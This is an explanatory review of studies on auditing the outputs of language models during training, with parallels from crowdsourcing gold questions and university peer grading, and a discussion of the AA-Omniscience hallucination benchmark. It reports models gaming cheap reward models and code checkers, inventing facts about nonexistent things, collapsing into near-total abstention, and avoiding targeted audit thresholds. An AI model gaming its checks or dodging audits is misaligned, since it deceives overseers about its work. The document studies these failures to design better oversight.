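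The researchers tested both versions at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which neither had seen in training. Before training, the model had answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. The matched version answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong, while the control answered 46% and got 31% wrong. Both kinds of training made the model more cautious, but raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points in the matched version and 2.2 in the control. The matched version scored higher on average, but the control scored higher in one of three training runs, and the difference could be due to chance.

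Part of the reason may lie in how the training compares responses. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a question, of which five are right and three are wrong. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers every reward by 0.3, so each right answer is still 0.43 points above the average of the other seven. The threshold affects what the model learns only if some of the eight responses are abstentions. Terven and colleagues point this out but don't claim that it explains their results.

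Training a second copy of the model to judge the answers, while leaving the answering model unchanged, produced clearer gains. The judge was trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions with known solutions. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23% to 15%. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, it also beat the filter on average but scored lower than always abstaining would have.

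The automatic grading may have made these scores too low. The program accepted only answers that matched a listed solution, and when the researchers reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct ones it had marked wrong. They chose the sample partly by grade, so it doesn't give the overall error rate. But at a threshold of 0.85, if the program rejected more than 15% of correct answers, a model would do better to abstain even when its answer was certain to be correct.

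Moon trained OLMo 3, one of the 7-billion-parameter models, on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less often as the threshold rose, answering 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, but the extra sentence had the same effect on it. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at the untrained threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.05 to 0.09.

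It may be easier to train a separate model for each fine. Moon reports that when Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with the fine stated in its prompt, the model responded only weakly to the fine. The models they trained for a single fine did better at high fines than a threshold applied from outside.

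## Experiments: training language models when only some outputs are checked

In the experiments described so far, a program compared every answer with the truth. That is often impractical, so developers train a model on a simpler check that covers every answer and run a better check on only some of them. Three studies from 2026 examine how audits affect training. They measure different outcomes, and none varies the audit rate for a model that can say "I don't know".

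| Study | Size of the trained model | What decides which outputs to audit | Outcome | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | A random draw or a fixed rule | Quality, as judged by other models | None provided |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | 0.5 billion | A random draw | Share of digit sequences that are correct | None |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 7 billion | A second model, trained alongside the first | Share of tasks answered with a wrong program | Yes |

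### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores each response by predicting how highly a better judge would rate it. Wang and colleagues used a smaller reward model that picked the better of two responses about 80% of the time. For audits, they used a trusted reward, the average score from two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters each. The trusted reward stands in for ground truth, though it is also only predicted by models.

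Without audits, the model learned to raise its score from the cheap reward model in ways that didn't raise its trusted score. By the end of training, 41% of its gain on the cheap reward model was not matched by a gain in its trusted score. Formatting, such as headings and bullet points, accounted for about a third of this excess.

An audit replaced a response's initial score with the trusted one and added a fine if the initial score was too high by more than a tolerance. The fine was F for each point beyond the tolerance. Suppose the initial score is 2, the trusted score is 0.5 and the tolerance is 1. The initial score is 1.5 too high, which is 0.5 beyond the tolerance, so the fine is half of F. The researchers kept q × F at 1, where q is the audit rate.

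| Audit rate q | Fine F per point | Reward if audited | Average fine | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −24.5 | 0.5 | 1.47 |
| 5% | 20 | −9.5 | 0.5 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.20 |

If Becker is right that harsher penalties can make up for less frequent checks, all three combinations should deter equally well. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the model three times under each. Two judge models then compared its responses to 300 prompts with those it gave before this training. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

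| Condition | Audit rate | Fine F per point | Win rate | Share of the cheap gain without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Audits of suspicious responses | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Trusted reward for everything | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | None |

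Rare audits with severe fines barely beat no audits. Across the three random-audit conditions with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, but the three runs at 5% varied more than the runs at other rates, so the shape of the trend is uncertain.

The rare fines halved the unsupported share of the gain but did not noticeably improve the model's responses. Its trusted score ended almost where it would have without audits.

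Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in the training signal. Their method adjusts the model according to each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The model wrote eight responses per prompt. Suppose all eight would score 2 without an audit, and an audit reduces one of them to −24.5. That response has an advantage of −26.5, and the other seven each get about +3.8, although they may be just as bad. With the smaller fine, the audited response would have an advantage of −4 and the others about +0.6. The lowest advantages in the actual runs were −28.7 at an audit rate of 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. A few fined responses can therefore dominate an update. At an audit rate of 2%, most prompts also provide no training signal from audits, because there is an 85% chance that none of the eight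 responses is audited. At 20%, the chance is 17%.

Noise may not be the whole explanation, because the frequent audits were also harsher on average. In the example, the average fine is the same in all three rows, but the average reward is lowest at the 20% audit rate because an audit also removes the inflated score, and frequent audits do this more often. This is also why q(1 + F) determined the incentive in the earlier theory. In the example, this quantity rises from 1.02 to 1.2 as the audit rate rises from 2% to 20%. To match the average reward at 20%, the fine at the 2% rate would have to be 77 per point instead of 50, which would increase the noise.

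To test how much the extra trusted scores help on their own, the researchers audited 5% of responses without a fine. The win rate rose by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with the fine, so most of the benefit at that audit rate seems to come from deterrence. They didn't run the same test at 2% or 20%, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results between those two rates comes from the extra trusted scores.

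### When the fine is too small for the audit rate

Random audits can also fail because the penalty doesn't deter cheating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs. The model could cheat on the routine check by supplying its own test function, which the check ran. A program that passed this check earned 3.5 points, and a well-formed one that failed earned 0.5. If an audit showed that the model had cheated to pass, the reward became −2.5.

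In one condition, the researchers audited a random third of the passing programs. A cheat then earned

0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5 ≈ 1.5

points on average, three times as much as an honest failure. Cheating rose from 24% of responses to between 46% and 56%. By this simple calculation, they would have had to audit more than half the passing programs, or lower the reward for a caught cheat to about −5.6.

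In another task, with a 3-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues used two corrections that scale up the effect of each audit to make up for skipped audits. Both reduced cheating, but they left the models 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than a targeted method with the same budget did. Auditing every passing program avoided nearly all of this loss, which suggests that the randomness of the audits caused much of it. This supports the idea that noise does harm even when the average penalty is right.

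Some training methods also limit how much a larger fine can achieve. The one used here, GRPO, can divide each advantage by the spread of the rewards for the same prompt. Li and colleagues prove that when it does, with eight responses per prompt, no advantage can fall below about −2.5, however large the fine. In one example with four cheats and four honest failures, auditing all the cheats pushes the model strongly away from cheating. Auditing 28% of them at random, with a larger fine to compensate, leaves the average push close to zero. A developer who uses this method therefore can't assume that halving the audit rate and doubling the fine will leave the incentive unchanged.

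### Choosing which responses to audit

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only suspicious responses. They scored each response with a second reward model, built on Llama instead of Qwen, that also took little compute to run. They audited a response if the Qwen model's score exceeded the Llama model's by more than a fixed threshold, chosen to flag 5% of the untrained model's responses. As training changed the model, the share flagged rose to 8.2%, so the number of targeted audits was harder to control.

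Targeting gave the highest win rate of any partial audit. However, it raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for random audits at 5%. The researchers conclude that the two are equally efficient. Measuring the gain per audit favours the lower audit rate, because random audits brought little further gain between 5% and 20%. At a rate of 8.2%, random audits would probably have reached a win rate of about 71%, two points below targeting. The data are too imprecise to show whether targeting works better, since its measured lead over random audits at 5% was 2.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3.

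A fixed rule also gives the model a threshold to stay under, much as audits that depend on workers' reports distort what they report. Wang and colleagues looked for this with a method economists use to detect taxpayers who keep their income just below a threshold. Responses just below the threshold were 3.7% more common than a smooth curve would predict under targeted audits, and 0.1% more common under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so this is only a first sign of avoidance. The overall audit rate also rose during training instead of falling.

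Li and colleagues targeted audits differently and found a much larger benefit. Their model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and their method first audited the problems on which the fewest programs passed. A cheat that passes when the other programs for the same problem fail has a large advantage, so GRPO reinforces it strongly, and catching it corrects the biggest mistake in the update. With the same penalty and budget rule as random selection, this method brought cheating close to zero within about ten training steps. It also needed about half as many audits, because fewer programs passed the basic check once cheating had declined.

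Auditing the problems with the fewest passes worked better than auditing random ones only when a caught cheat was penalized, rather than just given the score of an honest failure.

### Models that invent facts

A higher win rate doesn't show that audited models are more willing to admit ignorance. Wang and colleagues tested something close to that by asking the models about studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, 300 in all. They asked, for example, for the main provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest response is that the model can't verify that the act exists. The researchers also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

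| Model | Reward model used in training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Ordinary questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented such details almost every time. Models trained on the Llama reward model typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. They invented far less, but they stopped answering questions they could have got right. The Llama model's share of correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 35% to 2%. A reward that favours cautious wording whether or not the model knows the answer can therefore make a model abstain without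 making it honest about what it knows.

The researchers ran this probe only on the two models in the first rows of the table and on the 12 models they had trained without audits. They didn't run it on any audited model, so the experiment doesn't show whether audits reduce invention.

Audits might discourage invented answers. The trusted reward scored such answers from the two starting models much lower than honest uncertainty, so auditing one would push the model towards admitting uncertainty. But the training prompts rarely contained questions without an answer, so audits would have had few chances to catch this behaviour.

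### Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers

In the digit-rewriting task of *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the outcome is whether the model's answer is correct. Each prompt gives the replacement rules and a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. The automatic checker checks only those two digits, so a model that copies the hint passes.

The paper proves that a developer can't tell from the checker's own records whether some accepted answers are wrong. It compares two worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. The developer therefore needs some independent checks, and has to work out how many.

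The researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters that got 30.5% of answers right at the start. They audited each accepted answer with a probability of 100%, 50% or 25%. They used the audits to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make accepted wrong answers more likely, and moved the parameters the other way after each normal training step. They didn't fine wrong answers. Their main method also adjusts this correction so that it doesn't slow the growth in accepted answers, and a simpler version leaves out the adjustment.

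| Audit rate | Correct answers, main method | Correct answers, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

With the main method, cutting the audit rate to 25% reduced the number of audits per training run from about 293 to 72 and lowered correctness by two percentage points. That difference may be due to chance, because each figure with audits averages five runs, and the final test of each run used only 128 answers, so two points amount to fewer than three answers per run. Correctness was also lower at a 50% audit rate than at 25%. With full auditing, the main method learned faster than the simpler version, reaching 85% correctness on a separate set of problems after five of the 20 training rounds, compared with 66%.

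These audits caused less trouble than the rare fines that Wang and colleagues used, perhaps partly because the size of the updates was limited. The researchers divided each audited error by the audit rate, then rescaled the whole correction to match the size of the normal training step. The rescaling cancels out the division, so an error caught by a rare audit can't produce an enormous update.

The 25% audit rate was also high, giving between three and four audits per round, while a 2% rate would have given about six in the whole run. A model can always work out the right answer in this task by following the rules. The experiment shows that partial audits can stop a model from exploiting a bad checker, but it didn't test questions the model can't answer.

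### When the auditor needs a reason to check

In these experiments, a program drew the random audits at a rate the researchers set. Agarwal and colleagues instead model an auditor who chooses whether to check the answers that a "solver" writes. In their model, a larger fine reduces the number of checks but not the share of bad answers.

Suppose the solver earns 1 point for a good answer and also for a bad one that nobody checks. A bad answer brings him an extra gain, G, perhaps because it takes less work. If the auditor checks it, he loses the point and pays the fine, F. With an audit rate of q, he does better with bad answers when G is greater than q(1 + F) and with good answers when G is smaller. He is indifferent when

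q = G/(1 + F).

The auditor earns c for each bad answer she catches. Every check costs her k, and she loses a further w if the answer turns out to be good, because she has raised a false alarm. If a share b of the answers is bad, a check earns her bc − (1 − b)w − k on average, compared with nothing if she doesn't check. She is indifferent when

b = (w + k)/(c + w).

Together, these two conditions describe the only equilibrium if G is positive but smaller than 1 + F and the auditor gains more from catching a bad answer than she loses by checking. If the solver wrote only good answers, the auditor would stop checking. The solver would then switch to bad answers, the auditor would start checking again, and the solver would go back to good ones. At least one of them has a reason to change unless both are indifferent between their two actions. The equilibrium is called mixed because each side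 chooses between its two actions at random, with set probabilities.

Take G = 1, c = 5, w = 1 and k = 0.5.

| Fine F | Equilibrium audit rate | Share of answers that are bad | Share that are bad and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 25% | 23.75% |

The fine appears only in the formula for the audit rate. If the fine rises, fewer checks are enough to keep the solver indifferent, so the auditor cuts back to that level and more bad answers go unnoticed. To reduce the share of bad answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. If the auditor earned 14 points for each catch instead of 5, the share would fall to 1.5/15, or 10%, and the audit rate would stay the same.

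Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people did inspect less when punishments were higher. But offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts, so people don't seem to settle exactly at the equilibrium, and models may not either.

### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox disappears if the auditor can't reduce the checks. Suppose the fine is 4 points and a program checks 21% of answers, whatever it has found before. The solver then loses an average of 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 points for each bad answer and gains 1, so he stops writing bad answers on purpose. Without the commitment, the auditor checks 20% of answers, and a quarter of answers are bad. One more check per hundred answers is enough to change the outcome because the solver knows the checks will continue even after he behaves well.

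Becker's exchange also works again. With a fine of 19 and a firm commitment, an audit rate just above 5% is enough.

The difficulty is that the audits now find no errors, because every answer the program checks is good. Each check would therefore lose the auditor 1.5 points if she were still rewarded for catching errors. Anyone who judges her by the number of errors she finds will be tempted to cut her budget just when the audits are working. Honest mistakes ease the problem a little because some checks still find errors, but with these rewards she would need to find errors in at least a quarter of the answers to break even.

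*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) makes the same distinction for people who game an automated decision. If the decision-maker commits to an audit rate that these people can observe, the expected penalty determines whether they cheat. If the decision-maker hides the rate, their behaviour depends on what they believe it is. An organisation that checks 20% of claims but has a reputation for checking 10% deters cheating only as much as a known 10% rate would.

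Agarwal and colleagues propose combining a trained auditor's judgment with random checks. The auditor flags suspected errors, and a more expensive judge, such as a human expert, reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability, but doesn't review abstentions. A program makes the random draw after the solver has answered and the auditor has decided what to flag, so neither can know the result in advance. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, the solver and the auditor can both lose points, so flagging nothing doesn't protect the auditor from penalties.

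The random reviews keep the audit rate from falling below their fixed probability, even if the auditor stops flagging altogether. Whether that deters the solver still depends on the fine. With G = 1 and random reviews of 5%, the fine would have to be above 19. The auditor can also undermine deterrence by flagging good answers more often than bad ones, since good answers would then face more reviews. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this proposal in their experiments.

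### A solver that can abstain

The experiment tested a pair of models, a solver and an auditor, with 7 billion parameters each. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then saw the problem and the program, and either wrote a single test that it expected a faulty program to fail, or declined to object. A separate set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

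The researchers trained the two models in turn for 80 rounds. In their main version, a controller chose one of eight reward tables for each round, favouring those that had recently led to good outcomes. It scored outcomes on a fixed scale: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that nobody caught. For comparison, they also trained pairs with a single reward table throughout, and a solver without an auditor.

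Their "hallucination rate" is the share of all attempts at the problems that ended in a wrong program. It measures faulty code, so it isn't comparable with the share of invented facts in the probe by Wang and colleagues.

| Training | Hallucination rate after training |
|---|---|
| Changing reward tables | 28.6% |
| Default reward table throughout | 59.8% |
| Table with only 0 or 1 point for each outcome | 60.8% |
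| Solver alone, no pay for abstaining | 62.2% |

The rate started at 61.9%. The reported fall of 52% compares 28.6% with the best of the other three results. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems, the rate was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for the pair trained with rewards of 0 or 1.

Most of the improvement seems to come from abstaining, not from better programs. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer everything, 58% of its programs failed, not much less than the original 61.9%. On LiveCodeBench, 85% failed, the same as for the untrained model. But the solver chose well when to abstain. On the problems it had skipped when allowed to, 86% of its forced answers failed, and 99% failed on LiveCodeBench.

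If forcing answers changed nothing else, these figures suggest that the solver had skipped roughly a third of the original set of problems. For every 100 problems, it avoided about 29 wrong programs by abstaining and gave up about five correct ones.

The pair with the default table shows what happens when an auditor isn't committed to checking. In that table, a correct program earned the solver 1 point and an abstention earned 0.1. A wrong program lost 1 point if the auditor caught it and earned 0.1 if not. Leaving false alarms aside, the confidence above which the solver should answer depends on the share of wrong programs the auditor catches. This threshold is 55% if the auditor catches all of them and 38% if it catches half. If it catches none, the solver never has a reason to abstain.

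The auditor lost no points for declining to object, but it lost 0.15 points for a test that missed the fault, 1 point for a false alarm and 2 points for a badly formed test. In a check partway through training, it declined to object to 99.7% of programs. A wrong program then earned the solver as much as an abstention.

Training the solver alone can also make it abstain too often. The version in the table earned nothing for abstaining and kept guessing. When each abstention earned 0.1 points instead, the solver ended up abstaining on 97.5% of the problems and on all 400 problems from LiveCodeBench. A correct program earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing, so the solver should have answered whenever its confidence was above 10%. Abstaining on everything earned 0.1 points per problem, while the untrained model would probably have earned more than 0.3 by answering. This collapse clearly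 lowered the model's own reward, unlike Granite's collapse when abstentions earned 0.3 points.

It is hard to say which part of the main version was responsible for its results, because it combined an auditor, eight reward tables and a controller that kept measuring the results, and the researchers ran each version only once. By the end of training, the controller's estimates for the eight tables were all between 0.26 and 0.28, and the default table ranked third. Perhaps changing the rewards kept the auditor active when no single table would have, or perhaps the run was lucky.

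The scale of values gives a wrong program 0.5 if the auditor catches it, which is more than an abstention gets. If the auditor catches more than about 73% of wrong programs, a wrong answer therefore scores higher on average than an honest "I don't know". On LiveCodeBench, the main version had the fewest wrong programs but scored lower on this scale than the untrained model, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the main version's frequent abstentions.

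This experiment also does not test rare checks against the truth, because the separate set of tests ran on every program and a solver earned its point only by passing them. The auditor affected only the penalty for a wrong program.

### What small models can show

The noise in the average fine depends on how many responses go into each update, not on the size of the model. Wang and colleagues used 512 responses, so an audit rate of 2% gave about ten audits per update and 20% gave about a hundred. If the expected fine stays the same, the variance of the average fine in an update is roughly proportional to 1/(qn), where q is the audit rate and n is the number of responses. Auditing 2% of 5,120 responses would therefore give about as much noise in the average fine as Wang and colleagues had at 20%. Individual fines would still distort the comparison between responses to the same prompt. Rare,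 severe audits may work better in large training runs than they did here, but the experiment can't show how much better.

Larger models may also react to audits in ways that these models couldn't. Agarwal and colleagues didn't mention an auditor in their solver's instructions, so the solver could learn about audits only through its reward. A more capable model might infer the audit rule from what it knows about how developers train models. That could make a rare fine effective before the model had received one. Knowing the rule could also help the model recognise which responses are likely to escape a check. The slight crowding below the threshold in the targeted audits suggests that even a 1.7-billion-parameter model can begin to learn this.

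Honest abstention also requires a model to know roughly how likely it is to be right. The 7-billion-parameter solver had some of this ability, since it mostly skipped problems it would have got wrong. The digit task didn't require it, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure it in their audited models. To test the theory directly, researchers could adapt the experiment suggested earlier for paid workers by letting a model abstain and training it at several audit rates, adjusting the fine to keep the threshold the same. If the model abstained on the same questions at every rate, a developer could check fewer answers by raising the fine. The results on noise suggest that the model would follow the threshold less reliably when audits are rare.

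## Systems in use: planted questions, random review and AI benchmarks

Labour platforms, universities and companies that test AI models routinely check answers against the truth. Their experience shows what checks cost and how they fail, but it can't show how much a given audit rate increases honesty because there is no comparison group.

### Gold questions on labour platforms

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, describes gold questions as a fundamental and widely used way to control quality. Domain experts can supply the answers, or a program can generate the questions to keep costs down. Both are difficult because requesters often turn to crowds when they have no simple way to find the correct answers.

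Some requesters use the results only after the job, to estimate each worker's accuracy, while others use them during the work. In one system that Hettiachchi and colleagues cite, a worker with low accuracy is first warned to reread the instructions and then shut out of the task. A requester can impose this penalty even on a platform that forbids fines. A worker who expected to label another 2,000 photographs at one cent each loses $20 in expected pay.

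Such a filter can also penalize workers who admit they don't know. If the requester counts "I'm not sure" as a wrong answer, a worker may have to guess to keep her job.

The share of gold questions varies widely. In Shah and Zhou's tasks it ranged from 6% to 22%, and another study used one gold question for every four questions. A rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price, sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That gives 10 gold questions for 100 labels but only 100 for 10,000, so the audit rate falls from 10% to 1%. The rule is meant for measuring how good a worker is, which depends mainly on the number of checks, whereas deterrence depends on the share of labels checked. If unchecked labels earn full pay, a threshold of 0.75 requires a fine of 39 for the worker with 100 labels and 399 for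 the one with 10,000.

### When workers recognise the gold

Small pools of gold questions are a problem because the questions repeat, and workers notice and flag them. Suppose a requester has 50 gold questions and puts ten of them, chosen at random, into each batch of 100. When a worker starts her sixth batch, she has seen about 34 of the 50, so six or seven of the ten will be repeats.

If she recognises seven, the other 93 photographs contain only three gold questions, so their audit rate is 3.2% instead of 10%. With full pay for unchecked labels and a fine of 39, her threshold for labelling falls from 0.75 to about 0.22, and she labels every foggy photograph. If unchecked labels and abstentions earn the same, the threshold stays at 0.75, but her choice affects her expected pay only a third as much. She would then stop looking closely in the earlier example, where doing so was worthwhile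 only at an audit rate of about 10%.

The requester would also overestimate her accuracy. If she gets the seven familiar questions right and is right 60% of the time on everything else, she scores 88% on the gold questions.

Some requesters reveal gold questions on purpose, to give feedback. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around every face in a photograph, and compared five ways of improving the results. Neither bonuses after the task nor higher pay for photographs with more faces helped. Only "visible gold", which showed workers their accuracy as they went along, improved quality. The best version, which added warnings and bonuses and adjusted how often workers were tested, made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than the version without feedback did. The workers may have needed training more than motivation. But a requester can't test a worker again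 with a gold question once she has seen the answer.

### Drawing the checks after submission

A requester avoids this problem if he waits until the work comes in and then picks answers at random to check. When the worker labels a photograph, nobody has yet decided whether to check it, so she can't tell which photographs will be checked.

When he reviews answers after the work is done, his main expense is experts' time. Suppose 200 workers each label a batch, he wants ten checks per worker, and an expert judgment costs 50 cents. A pool of 50 gold questions costs $25, plus $20 for the 2,000 labels he buys on questions whose answers he already has. Reviewing 2,000 answers costs $1,000. He also has to wait for the review results before he can pay anyone, and he can't warn a careless worker halfway through a batch.

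Hettiachchi and colleagues mention a method that saves experts time by having them check the answers most useful for correcting the results and detecting faulty workers. This gives up some of the protection of random selection, since workers could learn which answers are likely to be checked.

### Spot checks in a university course

*Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) reports on three years of peer grading in a course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia. About 70 students wrote short weekly essays. In the system's final form, each student reviewed three classmates' essays, and an essay's mark was the median of its three reviews.

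Students began as "supervised" reviewers, and a teaching assistant marked every review they wrote. Those whose reviews were good enough became "independent", and each of their reviews then earned full marks unless an assistant checked it. In slides about the system, Wright and colleagues explain that supervision tests whether students can review well, while the random checks are meant to keep them motivated.

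The assistants checked every essay with a mark of 80% or more and a random selection of the rest, at a rate the paper doesn't give. Without the check on high marks, a student could have avoided the work by giving every essay a high grade. Students could appeal against low grades, which led to further checks. Under the 2012 rules on the University of British Columbia's *Computers and Society* page, about half of the checks on independent reviewers were completely random. The other half concentrated on essays that had unusually high marks or whose reviewers disagreed.

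Later figures suggest that assistants checked a large share of the essays. A successor system, *Mechanical TA 2*, served four classes of 118 to 194 students with 11 assignments each, and assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per class. That is more than a fifth of the essays in each class, even if the largest class had the fewest checks, though the checked essays included work by supervised students and many suspicious cases.

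The assistant gave a bad review a low mark, and could also go back and mark the student's earlier reviews or return the student to supervision. In 2012, peer review counted for 10% of the course grade, and a low mark also reduced the student's marks for unchecked reviews, since each of those received the student's average on checked reviews plus one point, up to a maximum of ten.

A student might have ten checked reviews that average 8.2 and 20 unchecked ones that earn 9.2 each. If she skims the next essay, writes a review worth 2 and an assistant checks it, she gets 6.2 points less than for her usual work. Her average also falls to 7.6, which lowers her marks for the unchecked reviews by a total of 11.3 points. If she values the effort of reading an essay properly at one point, an audit rate of about 6% is enough to make her read it. Under the later rule of full marks for unchecked reviews,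 she would lose only the 6.2 points, and the rate would need to be about 16%. Both rates would be lower if the calculation included the remarking of old reviews and the return to supervision.

In 2011 the standard for independence was too low, and many students went back to supervision after spot checks and appeals. In 2013 every student became independent by the end of the course, and only one went back to supervision along the way. Independent students wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones.

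None of these results isolates the effect of the spot checks. Independent students had earned that status by writing good reviews, so they would probably have done better anyway. Exam results also improved in 2013, but spot checks had been in place from the start, and that was the year the course introduced practice reviews with immediate feedback and a more detailed marking guide. Gao and colleagues write that the system worked effectively in practice, and the evidence supports this in the sense that the course could set weekly essays its assistants could never have graded alone. To learn whether the checks made students more careful, the university would have had to vary the audit rate between similar groups. Students also could not decline to grade an essay they felt unable to judge, so there is no evidence from this course about abstention.

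In a survey of student attitudes, Dawson (2015) found that many students still doubted their classmates' ability to review, although the staff were satisfied with it.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

A benchmark for AI models consists entirely of gold questions. Like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, argued that most benchmarks encourage guessing. Its own benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), deducts points for wrong answers.

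The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions are difficult and have short answers, such as the heating value of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. In the original paper's set-up, the model has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

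The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with partial answers and abstentions counting as zero. The fine is therefore 1 and the threshold is 0.5, although neither number appears in the instructions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36 in 2025. That reflects as badly on the models as on the rule, since 33 of them scored 0 or lower. The best score on the current, revised set of questions is 67.

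Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 35. Its main score is 50 minus 15, or 35, and its hallucination rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

The table gives rates from late 2026. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, which also gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The others are from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

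| Model | Effort | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Not given | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 can be calculated from its other results. It got 79% of the questions right and had a main score of 67, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. It has the highest main score of any model and one of the higher rates in the table.

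A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model ignores the scoring rule. Suppose a model answers 61 questions with 97% confidence and 30 with 66% confidence, abstains on the other nine, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. It will get about 79 right and 12 wrong, like Claude Fable 5.2. Every answer was worth giving at a threshold of 0.5, yet the model's hallucination rate is 57%. A low rate doesn't prove much either, because a model can reach 0% by never answering.

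Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. Claude Fable 5.2, run at different effort settings, holds the top three places on the main score, and the third-place score is 64. Gemini 4 Argon therefore scored no higher than 64, which, given its 4% rate, means it got at most about 66% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 wins when the fine for a wrong answer is 1. If the fine is 3, its score drops to about 43, and Gemini 4 Argon would overtake it by getting at least half of the questions right.

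### Whether the score changes any model

A finished model gains nothing from a good benchmark score. The fine can affect a model's behaviour only if the developer uses the score, or something like it, as a training reward or to choose between versions. Customers who choose models by their scores may give developers a reason to use scores this way.

Artificial Analysis includes the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, which gives developers a reason to lower it. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the share of missed questions on which the model didn't give a wrong answer makes up 5%. Cutting the hallucination rate from 50% to 25% adds 1.25 points to the index, as much as raising accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

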